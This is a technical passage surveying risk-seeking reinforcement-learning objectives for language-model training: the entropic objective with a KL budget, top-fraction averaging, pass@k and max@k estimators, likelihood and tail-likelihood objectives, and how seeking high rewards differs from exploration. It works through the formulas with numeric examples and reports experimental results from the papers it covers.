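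With right-or-wrong rewards, all correct answers tie for the highest reward. In a group of 16, the rule gives β = 2.7 when one answer is correct, 2.6 when four are and 3.8 when seven are, and the advantage of a correct answer is 13.3, 2.8 and 1.4 respectively. The rule has no solution when eight or more are correct. If β is then set to a very high upper limit, the advantage is 1.14 for eight correct answers and 0.36 for twelve, so rare successes still get more weight. Yuksekgonul and colleagues limit their method to continuous rewards and name sparse and binary rewards as the most important direction for future work.

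Continuous rewards can also produce ties when the model keeps repeating its best solution. These ties matter more in Riaz and colleagues' method, which uses β to set the strength of an exploration bonus. The bonus coefficient grows with β until β = 20 and then stays constant. It therefore reaches its maximum when more than half the candidates in a group tie for the best reward, or when one candidate in a group of eight leads seven equal ones by less than about 0.12. The coefficient also depends on the units of the reward, although the advantages do not.

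### Relative Entropy Policy Search

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the rule to *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010). Peters and colleagues wanted to stop a learning system from discarding useful experience. A policy that always repeats the best action seen so far improves quickly, but may settle on a poor solution because it has tried the alternatives too few times. Their method therefore maximises expected reward subject to a limit ε on the KL divergence between the new distribution of states and actions and the observed one.

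When each attempt is a single step, the solution is the observed distribution tilted by exp(R/η), where the temperature η is 1/β. They find η by minimising a convex function, which in the notation used here is

J_β + ε/β.

The derivative of (K(β) + ε)/β with respect to β is zero when βK′(β) − K(β) = ε. The left side is the KL divergence of the tilted distribution, so minimising this expression gives the same β as bisection. For the batch of four with ε = ln 2, the minimum is 0.806, the highest mean reward that any reweighting within the budget can reach. Moldovan and Abbeel minimise a quantity of the same form in planning, where ε = ln 2 corresponds to δ = 1/2.

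This minimum is also why a program can hold β fixed while it computes the gradient. At the minimum, a small change in β has no first-order effect on J_β + ε/β, so the gradient of the best reachable mean equals the gradient of J_β with β held constant. TTT-Discover leaves out the factor 1/β, so its ideal update for each starting solution is β times this gradient. The extra factor β keeps the update from shrinking as the differences in reward shrink.

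Unlike TTT-Discover, Relative Entropy Policy Search uses ε as an upper limit rather than a target, so ties cause no contradiction. It also moves the policy all the way to the tilted distribution, whereas TTT-Discover uses the tilt only to weight a gradient step.

Peters and colleagues advise that the limit ε should depend on the problem and the number of samples, and warn that a very large value can destroy the policy. The limit did not prevent premature convergence. In simulated robot table tennis, a policy that began with a success rate of about 24 per cent could quickly get stuck at about 39 per cent, while better starting policies led to rates of up to 59 per cent.

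Later work continued to limit the divergence instead of fixing the temperature. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) explains that the temperature is hard to tune. *SPO* (2024) reports that a divergence limit is less sensitive to the reward scale, and that one limit worked in every environment tested. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses sampled actions to estimate the function to be minimised, much as TTT-Discover uses a batch.

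### Fixed values, normalised rewards and schedules

A fixed β is the simplest choice and makes sense when the reward has a stable scale. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' adaptive rule outperformed a fixed β of 2 in a single comparison on a GPU kernel, though they acknowledge that a schedule tuned to the task might have performed as well.

Another option is to divide the rewards by the batch's standard deviation and use a fixed β. This also removes the effect of units, and for normally distributed rewards β = 1.18 on the normalised scale matches the ln 2 budget. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation from Suboptimal Experts* (2020) uses the standard deviation to choose an initial temperature, then adjusts it to meet a KL limit. Normalisation alone protects much less against outliers than the KL budget does. If one of 64 candidates has a higher reward than the other 63, which are all equal, it gets 99.5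 per cent of the weight at a normalised β of 1.18, compared with 31 per cent under the KL budget.

A schedule changes β as the search proceeds. Schedules are usually modeled on annealing, in which a search starts at a high temperature and cools gradually. Cooling here means raising β. Scheduling β directly requires some idea of how the rewards will change. A constant KL budget adjusts β automatically, doubling it whenever the spread of rewards halves. A search can also vary the budget.

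In 2026, Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these choices. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reduce the product of area and delay for a circuit from the open-source C910 processor. Each run produced 3,200 candidates. Two runs varied the KL budget along a smooth curve, and another used a controller that adjusted it at every step.

| KL budget | Best reward | Reduction in area × delay |
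|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by the controller | 25.72 | 59.4% |
| Falling from 1.1 to 0.3 | 21.02 | 49.8% |
| Fixed at ln 2 | 19.38 | 45.3% |
| Rising from 0.3 to 1.1 | 15.91 | 32.5% |

The falling schedule did better than the rising one, the opposite of what we would expect from annealing. A larger budget concentrates the weights, so the falling schedule begins with its most selective updates, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as exploring early and exploiting late.

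Each row is a single run, and the best rewards in the development runs on this circuit ranged from 15.6 to 25.7, nearly the same range as in the table. With four runs of each kind, the controller's average best reward was only 0.67 higher than the fixed budget's, well within the variation between runs (p = 0.51). The controller's results varied less (standard deviation 0.56 against 1.48), but four runs are too few to establish that difference either.

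On a second circuit, the run with the controller reached 12.55 and the run with the fixed budget reached 9.86. The improvement came around step 30, when both runs still had a budget of ln 2. The controller raised its budget only around step 50, so it cannot have caused the improvement. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and present the controller as a possible aid to robustness, not as a proven way to find better designs. So there is little evidence so far for any particular schedule, or for ln 2 over other budgets.

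### What to monitor during a run

With a fixed β, the effective number of candidates, N·exp(−KL), shows whether the updates are too concentrated. Under the KL-budget rule, it equals N/2 unless the search for β fails, so it is useful mainly as a check for ties and equal rewards. Zhou and colleagues' controller tracks this number, the model's divergence from its original version, how often groups have constant rewards, and how often the search for β reaches its limit.

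The top candidate's share can vary even when the KL divergence is fixed. In a group of 64, the divergence is ln 2 both when the weight is split equally among 32 candidates and when a lone outlier has a 31 per cent share. The effective number of candidates, measured as one divided by the sum of the squared weights, is 32 in the first case and about 9 in the second. A candidate with a high share is worth testing again before training on it, especially if its score is a noisy timing. A sudden rise in β is also a reason to compare the spread of rewards with the measurement error.

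The batch mean and maximum should be plotted separately. If the mean rises while the maximum stays flat, the model is getting better at reproducing solutions it already has. In Zhou and colleagues' single run with ordinary average-reward training, the mean rose but the best candidate in each batch stayed below the level reached with the entropic objective. If the maximum rises while the mean stays low, the search may be working as intended, if the new best scores hold up when remeasured.

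## Other objectives that favour the top of the distribution

A value of β means little without the reward scale, so TTT-Discover recomputes β for every batch. Other objectives have settings that are easier to interpret. For the top-fraction average, the only setting is the share of candidates to include. For pass@k and its graded version, max@k, it is the number of attempts a user will make. Likelihood objectives maximise the logarithm of the chance of success, and their only setting is the number of candidates per batch.

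For rewards between 0 and 1, one formula covers all of these. Let p(τ) be the probability that a candidate scores above a threshold τ. The expected reward is the area under p(τ) as τ runs from 0 to 1. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, write a wider class of objectives as

∫₀¹ φ(p(τ)) dτ.

The slope φ′(p) is the weight that training gives to increasing the probability p of reaching a threshold. For the expected reward, φ(p) = p, so every threshold has weight 1. The entropic objective J_β gives threshold τ the weight exp(βτ)/E[exp(βR)], so it favours high thresholds. The alternatives favour thresholds that the sampler rarely reaches, however high or low they are.

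### Averaging the top fraction

For deep symbolic regression, Petersen and colleagues replaced the mean reward with the average over the best share ε of candidates:

J_ε = E[R | R ≥ q_ε],

where q_ε is the reward that only a fraction ε of candidates reach. With ε = 1 this is the expected reward, and as ε shrinks it approaches the highest reward.

The threshold q_ε moves as the sampler changes, and this affects the gradient. The share above the threshold must stay at ε, so any probability that training adds there pushes out an equal amount at the threshold itself, where candidates score q_ε. The net gain from making a candidate more likely is therefore R − q_ε, and

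∇J_ε = E[(R − q_ε) ∇log π | R ≥ q_ε].

In a batch, each candidate above the threshold gets weight (R − q_ε)/ε, and the rest get zero. The threshold serves as the baseline, which the user chooses in an ordinary policy gradient. For a batch with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is the median, 0.45, and the weights are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9. Petersen and colleagues adapted the rule from risk-averse training, which uses only the bottom fraction of candidates.

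Learning stops when more than a fraction ε of candidates tie for the highest reward, because the threshold then equals that reward and every weight is zero. For right-or-wrong answers with success probability p, the top-fraction average is p/ε when p is below ε and 1 otherwise. With ε = 0.2, the objective reaches its maximum once the model solves a problem one time in five. This is harmless if the user only needs to find a formula once, but it is a problem if the model must answer reliably.

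Petersen and colleagues tested the method on the Nguyen benchmark, a set of 12 formulas that a program must recover from data points. Their neural network writes a formula symbol by symbol, and a numerical optimiser fits any constants. The reward is 1/(1 + error), where error is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the target values. They did 100 runs per target formula and tried 2 million candidates in each run. A run succeeded only if its best candidate was algebraically identical to the target. They compared the top-fraction rule with the ordinary policy gradient and with priority queue training, which teaches the network to imitate the best formulas found so far. All three used the same network and constraints, and the researchers tuned each one separately.

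| Formula | Top fraction | Priority queue | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 100% | 93% | 1% |
| √x | 96% | 21% | 5% |
| log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1) | 35% | 41% | 3% |
| x⁴ − x³ + y²/2 − y | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 83.6% | 75.2% | 46.7% |

Priority queue training closed more than three quarters of the gap between the ordinary gradient and the top-fraction rule, so most of the improvement came from concentrating on the best formulas, by either method. The top-fraction rule was less sensitive to noise, though. When Petersen and colleagues added random errors to the rewards on the first formula in the table, the rule's recovery rate stayed stable, while the success of priority queue training came to depend heavily on chance.

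The expectation problem appeared on √x, where the ordinary gradient finished with the higher mean reward over the whole batch but a lower top-fraction average and a worse best formula.

Even with the top-fraction rule, the search could narrow too soon. Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Exploration in Policy Gradient Search*, found that the network soon stopped varying the first symbols of its formulas, which closed off whole branches of the search. Before training, it also generated nearly every formula at the maximum length. They gave a larger bonus for variety in the early symbols and discouraged very short or very long formulas. These changes raised average recovery on the same benchmark from 83.8 to 88.4 per cent and reduced the average number of training steps from 593 to 429.

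### Choosing a number of attempts

Later work on language models replaced the share ε with a number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The derivative of pass@k with respect to p, the probability that one attempt succeeds, is k(1 − p)^(k−1). This is the weight that training gives to raising p. The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, which is the only case where success on the remaining attempt changes the result. For k = 8, the weight is 7.5 at p = 0.01, 3.8 at p = 0.1 and 0.06 at p = 0.5. Ordinary training gives every problem a weight of 1, so pass@8 gives a problem more weight only if p is below about 0.26.

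With graded rewards, the expected best of k attempts is ∫₀¹ [1 − (1 − p(τ))^k] dτ, so each threshold has the same weight as a pass-or-fail problem with success probability p(τ). The policy gradient starts from the highest reward in a group of k and credits it to every member. Subtracting the best reward among the other k − 1 leaves the average gradient unchanged, because that quantity doesn't depend on the candidate in question. What remains is the candidate's improvement over the others:

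weight of a candidate scoring r = k × E[max(r − best of k − 1 others, 0)].

A candidate that doesn't beat the others has no improvement to its credit, however good its score.

### Getting the gradient from one batch

A batch of N candidates contains many groups of k, so Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, compute each candidate's weight from the whole batch instead of drawing a separate group for every estimate. One of their estimators averages a candidate's improvement over every possible set of k − 1 others. They report that policies trained with larger k solve more and harder problems, and that varying k gradually during training improves both pass@1 and pass@k. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) confirms that their estimator for right-or-wrong answers increases pass@k on average.

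*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in this estimator, which is that no candidate has a negative advantage because an improvement is never negative. In the batch of four with k = 2, the average improvements are 0, 0.067, 0.133 and 0.533. The update raises the probability of the candidate scoring 0.4 because it beats the one scoring 0.2, although both are poor.

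Because the average of ∇log π is zero, these positive weights cancel out over many batches, and the average gradient is correct. But in any single batch, they push the sampler towards the candidates it happened to draw. The usual remedy is to subtract the average weight of the other candidates, but that introduces a bias here because each candidate's own reward helped determine the others' improvements.

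Takashiro and colleagues avoid the bias with a *leave-two-out* baseline. For candidate i, they recalculate every other candidate's improvement with i left out of the batch, and subtract the average. The result is the average best score of groups that include the candidate minus the average best score of groups that exclude it. In the example, the advantages become −0.167, −0.167, −0.100 and +0.433, which add up to zero.

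They tested the correction with k = 2 on five mathematics benchmarks, drawing 1,024 answers per problem. Compared with Walder and Karkhanis's estimator, it raised average pass@256 by 5.2 per cent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On the Llama model, an indirect measure of gradient noise, calculated from the optimiser's running averages, was 77.4 per cent lower at the end of training, averaged over three runs. Ordinary GRPO remained competitive when the user had only a few attempts.

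Chen and colleagues (2025) had already used centred advantages for right-or-wrong answers. In Takashiro and colleagues' restatement, Chen's method calculates an answer's advantage by taking the average result of the groups that include it, subtracting the average result of all groups, and dividing by the standard deviation. Within one problem, the update has the same direction as with the leave-two-out baseline. The division gives more weight to problems on which groups nearly always fail or nearly always succeed.

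Centring doesn't restore learning on easy problems. Suppose 13 of 16 answers are correct and k = 4. Every possible group of four then includes a correct answer, so all the centred advantages are zero and the three mistakes have no effect on training.

### When later attempts can use earlier results

Max@k training assumes that the k attempts are independent, but a search can often do better by taking earlier results into account. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that has two attempts and keeps the better result. On each attempt, the agent can choose a safe action, which pays 0.5 but fails with a small probability, or a risky action, which pays 1 a quarter of the time.

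Suppose the safe action fails 10 per cent of the time. The best fixed plan uses each action once and has an expected best result of 0.588. An agent that can react to the first result starts with the safe action. If it succeeds, the agent can gamble without lowering its best result, and if it fails, it tries the safe action again. This raises the expected best result to 0.608.

Poiani and colleagues construct problems in which adapting to earlier attempts improves the expected best result over plans fixed in advance, even plans that use a different policy for each attempt. The improvement factor approaches at least 1.24 as the number of attempts grows. Besides its position in the current attempt, an optimal agent needs to know only the best total reward from earlier attempts and the reward collected so far in this one.

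The agent uses its best result so far to judge whether it can safely take a risk, and its current total to judge whether it needs to. Poiani and colleagues prove that ignoring either one can make the agent perform worse. Finding an exactly optimal plan is computationally hard, but they give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal one.

Learning also takes more data. In their setting, which has a finite number of states and lets the learner test any action in any state, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to k because rare successes matter. When an action succeeds with probability around 1/k, raising that probability by ε/k increases the chance of at least one success in k attempts by about ε. Detecting a difference Δ in a small probability p takes about p/Δ² samples, which here is k/ε². For k = 64, learning may therefore take 64 times as many samples as for a single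 attempt at the same accuracy.

### Pass@k as a different β for each problem

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) studies the final sampler that pass@k training produces when a KL penalty keeps it close to a reference model. The paper uses *sharpening* to mean concentrating probability on solutions that the model already finds easily.

With an ordinary reward, the best sampler is the tilted distribution q_β. For pass@k, they prove that it is also a tilt of the reference model, but with β replaced by

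β × k(1 − p*)^(k−1),

where p* is the success probability after training. In effect, each problem has its own β, and harder problems have larger ones. Since p* appears in its own formula, one has to solve for it numerically. For β = 2, the equation gives these success rates:

| Reference model | Best sampler for pass@1 | Best sampler for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 24% |
| 10% | 45% | 40% |
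| 50% | 88% | 61% |

Pass@4 training gives up much of the improvement on the easy problem, where four attempts usually succeed anyway, for a larger improvement on the hard problem.

This result allows training for pass@k with one answer per problem at each step. Matrenok and colleagues estimate the reference model's success rate on every problem once, before training, and scale the rewards accordingly. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, this method performed about as well as Walder and Karkhanis's for k = 2 and k = 4. It needed a fraction as many new answers, and the initial estimates added at most 5 per cent to training time. The comparison used the smallest group size that Walder and Karkhanis's method allows, so it doesn't show how their method performs with larger groups.

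They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT on mathematics and tested them on AIME 2026, which was held after both models were released. Training with k above 1 usually improved single-attempt accuracy less than ordinary training did, but it gave better results when the models had more attempts. The same pattern held for the Qwen model on hard programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed. Here they optimised each answer's percentile among the reference model's answers rather than its score, so the experiment didn't test max@k on the raw rewards.

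### Maximising the log-probability of success

Choosing k is hard when the number of attempts is unknown or problems vary widely in difficulty. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) avoids the choice for right-or-wrong answers by maximising log p, where p is the probability of a correct answer, as most supervised training does. For such answers, maximising the entropic objective with a very large β amounts to the same thing.

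The logarithm turns out to contain pass@k for every k. Expanding log p around p = 1 gives

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Since (1 − p)^k equals 1 − pass@k, differentiating gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + (1/2)∇pass@2 + (1/3)∇pass@3 + …

The factor 1/k cancels the k in the weight k(1 − p)^(k−1), so the total weight is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, which equals 1/p. Keeping only the first T terms gives a weight of (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p, which is 1 for T = 1, as in ordinary training, and approaches 1/p as T grows.

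Their estimator needs only a small change to ordinary training. The gradient of log p is the average of ∇log π over successful answers, so the program averages ∇log π over the successes in a batch of N answers and makes no update if there are none. A batch contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the average update is that probability times ∇log p, which is exactly the gradient of the series stopped at T = N. Drawing more answers therefore moves the objective closer to log p as well as reducing the noise, whereas in ordinary training it only reduces the noise.

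In practice, Tajwar and colleagues use the advantage

(r − average reward)/average reward,

which shifts the stopping point to N − 1. This is also the limit of the undivided entropic advantage for right-or-wrong rewards as β grows, if the candidate's own score stays in the average. A single correct answer out of 16 has an advantage of +15. If 15 are correct, the one mistake has an advantage of −1, so this rule doesn't share RS-GRPO's weakness at correcting occasional mistakes.

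The experiments cover four kinds of problem, including image classification and randomly generated mazes. In image classification, where exact maximum likelihood training is possible, the method came close to it when the batches were large enough, while the ordinary policy gradient made almost no progress. On the mazes, the method did better with 4 attempts per maze than RLOO did with 128, and with 16 attempts it also beat GRPO with 128. RLOO is ordinary average-reward training in which the baseline for each candidate is the mean reward of the others.

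Tajwar and colleagues trained a small language model for 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes and then lost much of their pass@k. Maximum likelihood training improved more slowly at first but overtook them after about 30 passes and finished higher.

In the largest test, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. On four benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the new models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same success rate. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, pass@k was also higher than in the untrained model. The version of GRPO in this comparison divides by the standard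 deviation, which gives a problem the weight 1/√(p(1 − p)). That weight rises again for very easy problems, from 2 at p = 0.5 to 10 at p = 0.99, and they suspect that this contributes to GRPO's loss of pass@k.

### Treating each threshold as a test

Maximum likelihood training needs a definition of success, which a graded reward doesn't provide. If only a perfect score counts, there may be no successes to learn from, while a lower pass mark gives the model no reason to improve once it has passed. Ramasubramanian and colleagues treat every threshold as a separate pass-or-fail test and average the logarithms:

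J_tail = ∫₀¹ log p(τ) dτ.

Each threshold has a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability that the sampler exceeds it, so a threshold exceeded 1 per cent of the time has a weight of 100. Expanding log p as a series at every threshold shows that the gradient is the sum over k of the gradient of the expected best of k samples, weighted by 1/k. With right-or-wrong rewards, all the thresholds are the same test, so the objective reduces to log p.

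The exact objective is minus infinity if the sampler can never reach the highest thresholds. A finite batch avoids this because, as before, it stops the series after N terms. At each threshold, the program divides one unit of credit equally among the candidates that exceed it, then sums each candidate's credit over all the thresholds below its score. In the batch of four, all the candidates share the credit up to 0.2, three share it from 0.2 to 0.4, two share it from 0.4 to 0.5, and the best candidate gets all of it from 0.5 to 0.9. From lowest to highest score, the credits are 0.050, 0.117, 0.167 and 0.567. Subtracting their mean gives advantages of −0.175, −0.108, −0.058 and +0.342.

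Ramasubramanian and colleagues first trained a model to draw boxes around objects in photographs, rewarding it for the overlap between the drawn and correct boxes. Tail-likelihood training with 16 attempts per image beat GRPO and RLOO with 1,024. Max@k training matched tail-likelihood training on the best of 1,024 boxes when both used the same number of training attempts, but its average box was considerably worse.

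In a maze task, the starting models' rates of finding a shortest path ranged from about 1 per cent of attempts down to 0.01 per cent. Tail-likelihood training learned reliably from the weakest of these models, but GRPO and RLOO did not. Its advantage shrank as the starting models improved, so it helped most where successes were possible but rare.

The third task was clicking on the right element in a screenshot. Tail-likelihood training had about the same single-attempt accuracy as RLOO, but it matched RLOO's success rate after 1,024 attempts in 8 attempts with a 3-billion-parameter model and 4 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Its success rate after one attempt was higher than GRPO's after 1,024, which suggests that the GRPO baseline was unusually weak.

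The final task was to make C++ programs run faster. The reward was the speed-up for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, so copying the original program earned 1. At the start, 74.4 per cent of Qwen3-1.7B's attempts were incorrect, 23.5 per cent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 per cent were correct and faster. Ramasubramanian and colleagues measured running times in a simulator, which removes timing noise, and trained three models with each method.

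| Training method | Average best speed-up in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|
| Tail likelihood | 7.7× |
| GRPO | 0.98× |
| RLOO | 0.96× |

GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input, with more than 98 per cent of their programs correct and a mean reward just under 1. Tail-likelihood training produced more incorrect programs but raised the mean reward to 2.92, so it did better even on the measure that GRPO and RLOO are designed to maximise. Those two methods had become stuck, whereas the ordinary gradient on √x ended with a higher average and a worse best result. The program experiment doesn't compare tail likelihood with max@k or the entropic objective, so it doesn't show whether they would also have avoided copying.

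### Comparing the settings

Sampler A, with its higher mean, and sampler B, with its wider spread, show how the settings relate to one another.

| Objective | Setting at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|
| Expected best of N (max@k) | N = 7 |
| Top-fraction average | ε below about 0.22 |
| Entropic objective | β above about 10.7 |
| Tail likelihood | batches of about 130 |

For normal rewards, the top-fraction average is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, where the multiple depends only on ε. B overtakes A when this multiple exceeds 1.33, the same threshold as for the expected best of N. Under tail likelihood, B overtakes A only with a much larger batch, because the series starts with the ordinary average at full weight and the later terms that favour B have small weights. Tail likelihood is therefore less risk-seeking than max@k with k equal to the batch size.

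If every reward is multiplied by ten, β falls to 1.07 and the other settings stay the same, so ε and k are easier to carry over from one problem to another. They also work better with heavy tails, because the top-fraction average and the expected best of k are finite whenever the average absolute reward is finite.

The size of a reward still affects the update. The next table gives the advantages in the batch of four, divided by the top candidate's advantage to make the columns comparable.

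| Reward | Ordinary | Top half | Max@2, uncentred | Max@2, centred | Tail likelihood | Entropic, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.51 | −0.56 |
| 0.4 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.13 | −0.38 | −0.32 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.23 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tail likelihood and the entropic objective at β = 2 are nearly identical here, but they respond differently to an outlier. If the top score were 4.9 instead of 0.9, its weight before centring would be about nine times as large under max@2 and about eight times as large under tail likelihood. The entropic objective with a fixed β would give that candidate almost all the weight in the batch, but TTT-Discover's KL budget prevents this. A false high score can also distort an update under max@k or tail likelihood unless the program limits or normalises the advantages.

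The objectives differ most on problems that the model already solves often. For right-or-wrong rewards, these are the weights they give to raising the success probability p:

| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-fraction average, ε = 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass@8 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
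| Log-probability, 16 terms | 14.9 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Log-probability, exact | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The top-fraction average and pass@8 give almost no weight to a problem that the model solves nine times in ten. This may be why, in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, methods that train on pass@k usually matched or beat RS-GRPO at 32 attempts but had lower accuracy at one. The log-probability gives the most weight to hard problems but also gives easy ones slightly more than ordinary training does, so it suits a model that must be reliable on its first attempt as well as successful after many.

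## Whether seeking extremes is a form of exploration

The entropic objective, max@k and tail likelihood all favour samplers whose rewards spread upwards. Papers often call this exploration, but rewards can spread because of either chance or ignorance. A fair die gives varied results however well the player knows it, because of chance, or *aleatoric uncertainty*. A sealed box has fixed contents, so the player is unsure of them only through ignorance, or *epistemic uncertainty*, which opening the box removes. Exploration means choosing trials that will reduce ignorance, so an objective that rewards any spread encourages exploration only when the spread comes from ignorance.

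### A sure reward against a gamble

Suppose a searcher can take a sure reward of 0.5 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The gamble has the higher J_β when

0.9 + 0.1·exp(β) > exp(β/2).

Substituting x = exp(β/2) turns this into (x − 1)(x − 9) > 0. When β is positive, x is greater than 1, so the gamble ranks higher when x > 9, or β > 2·ln 9 ≈ 4.4.

That ranking is right for someone who must choose one option for all their draws, has at least seven draws and keeps the best result. The chance of at least one success is 46.9 per cent with six gambles and 52.2 per cent with seven. The ranking is wrong for someone who gets only one draw, since the gamble then yields 0.4 less on average than the sure reward. A searcher who may mix the options needs only two draws for the gamble to be worthwhile, because taking the sure reward once and gambling once gives an expected best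 of 0.55.

None of these people learns anything from the gamble, because they already know its odds. They would learn from a sealed source that, with probability 0.1, pays 1 on every draw and otherwise pays 0 on every draw. The first draw has the same distribution as the gamble, but it also reveals what all later draws will pay.

| | Sure reward | Known gamble | Sealed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward of one draw | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
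| J_β at β = 5 | 0.5 | 0.551 | 0.551 |
| Expected best of seven draws | 0.5 | 0.522 | 0.1 |
| Average over 100 uses, trying the option once and then choosing freely | 0.5 | 0.496 | 0.546 |

J_β depends only on the distribution of one draw, so it is the same for the gamble and the sealed source at every β, even though they suit different people. Repeating the gamble helps someone who keeps the best result, while repeating the sealed source is pointless. Trying the sealed source once helps even a risk-neutral user who has at least ten uses ahead, because a success improves every later use and a failure wastes only one. A taste for risk is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for exploration.

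Research on bandits generally treats seeking extremes and exploring as separate. Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi, in *A General Framework for Bandit Problems Beyond Cumulative Objectives*, study learners judged by criteria such as entropic risk or the average of the worst outcomes. The criterion determines which source is best, but the learner still needs a separate method to find it. They use an upper confidence bound, which gives each source an optimistic rating within the range the data so far allow. The learner's shortfall per trial against the ideal strategy then shrinks at a rate of roughly 1/√T over T trials, or (log T)/T if the criterion is smooth enough.

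### A planner that counts on good luck

The same confusion can arise when a reward depends on several steps. Planning programs usually work backwards with a Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it. The exponential version, which goes back to Howard and Matheson, is

V_h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ P(s′|s, a) exp[β V_{h+1}(s′)] }.

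Here h counts the steps, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, P gives the probability of each next state s′, and the sum runs over all s′. V_h(s) is the highest J_β that any plan can achieve for the total remaining reward. The recursion works because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the reward already earned factors out of the average. As β goes to zero, the logarithmic term becomes the ordinary average of V_{h+1}.

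With a discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards, the recursion uses a smaller β at each step, because J_β of γ times a reward equals γ·J_{βγ} of that reward. A planner that is risk-seeking now is therefore less so for decisions further ahead, and its best action in the same state can depend on the time step.

The variational identity shows what kind of planner this is. For positive β, the logarithmic term equals

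max over Q of { average of V_{h+1} under Q − KL(Q, P)/β },

and the maximising Q is P tilted towards states with high values. The planner chooses as if it could bend the odds in its favour, at a cost for each nat of bending.

Suppose a path has two stages that each succeed with probability 0.3, and it gives a reward of 1 only if both succeed. The true chance of success is 9 per cent. At β = 5, the tilted probabilities are 95.1 per cent for the first stage and 98.5 per cent for the second, so the planner acts as if the path succeeded 93.6 per cent of the time. After the KL penalty, the path's value is 0.532, so the planner chooses it over a sure 0.5. A failure provides no new information, because the planner already has the true probabilities, and it will make the same choice next time. Over many attempts, its average reward is 0.09, compared with 0.5 from the sure option.

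If every action has only one possible result, the logarithmic term is the value of the next state, so the equation is the same for every β and the optimal plan is the risk-neutral one. Writing a program is an example, because adding a word to a text always produces the same longer text. β can still affect training in such cases, but only through the weight it gives to the sampler's own random choices.

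### The highest reward along a path

The exponential Bellman equation adds up rewards along a path. In drug design, a search may build a molecule by a series of reactions and want only the best molecule it makes on the way. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum in the Bellman equation with a maximum:

Q(s, a) = E[max(r(s, a), γ·Q(s′, a′))],

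where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and a′ is the next action.

The first test used a small grid of gold mines, with 11 moves per run. The path along the bottom row has a total reward of 27.5, and its richest mine is worth 6. The path along the top row totals 26.8 but includes a mine worth 9. In ten runs of each method, the standard algorithm always settled on the bottom row, and the new algorithm always on the top row.

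They then changed an existing program for designing molecules in the same way and trained it for 400,000 steps. The best predicted activity against three HIV targets rose from 7.89 to 7.97, from 7.55 to 7.67 and from 9.05 to 9.20. These gains are small, and the scores come from trained predictors. The results were also sensitive to the discount factor, whose best value differed between rewards.

The recursion is correct for deterministic outcomes but fails for random ones, because it averages the possible future rewards before comparing them with the current one. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives a counterexample. An agent receives 6 at the first step. At the second, it can choose between an even chance of 12 or 0 and an even chance of 9 or 7.

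| Second step | Average of the second reward | Value under the recursion | True expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or 0 | 6 | max(6, 6) = 6 | (12 + 6)/2 = 9 |
| 9 or 7 | 8 | max(6, 8) = 8 | (9 + 7)/2 = 8 |

The recursion picks the wrong gamble, because it ignores the fact that an agent with 6 in hand loses nothing when the second reward is 0. An agent that arrived at the second step with nothing should prefer 9 or 7. The best action thus depends on the highest reward so far, which Veviurko and colleagues add to the state as a variable y. Without discounting, their recursion is

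v(s, y) = E[v(s′, max(y, r))],

with v = y at the end of the path. They prove that a discounted version converges and that standard learning algorithms can use it.

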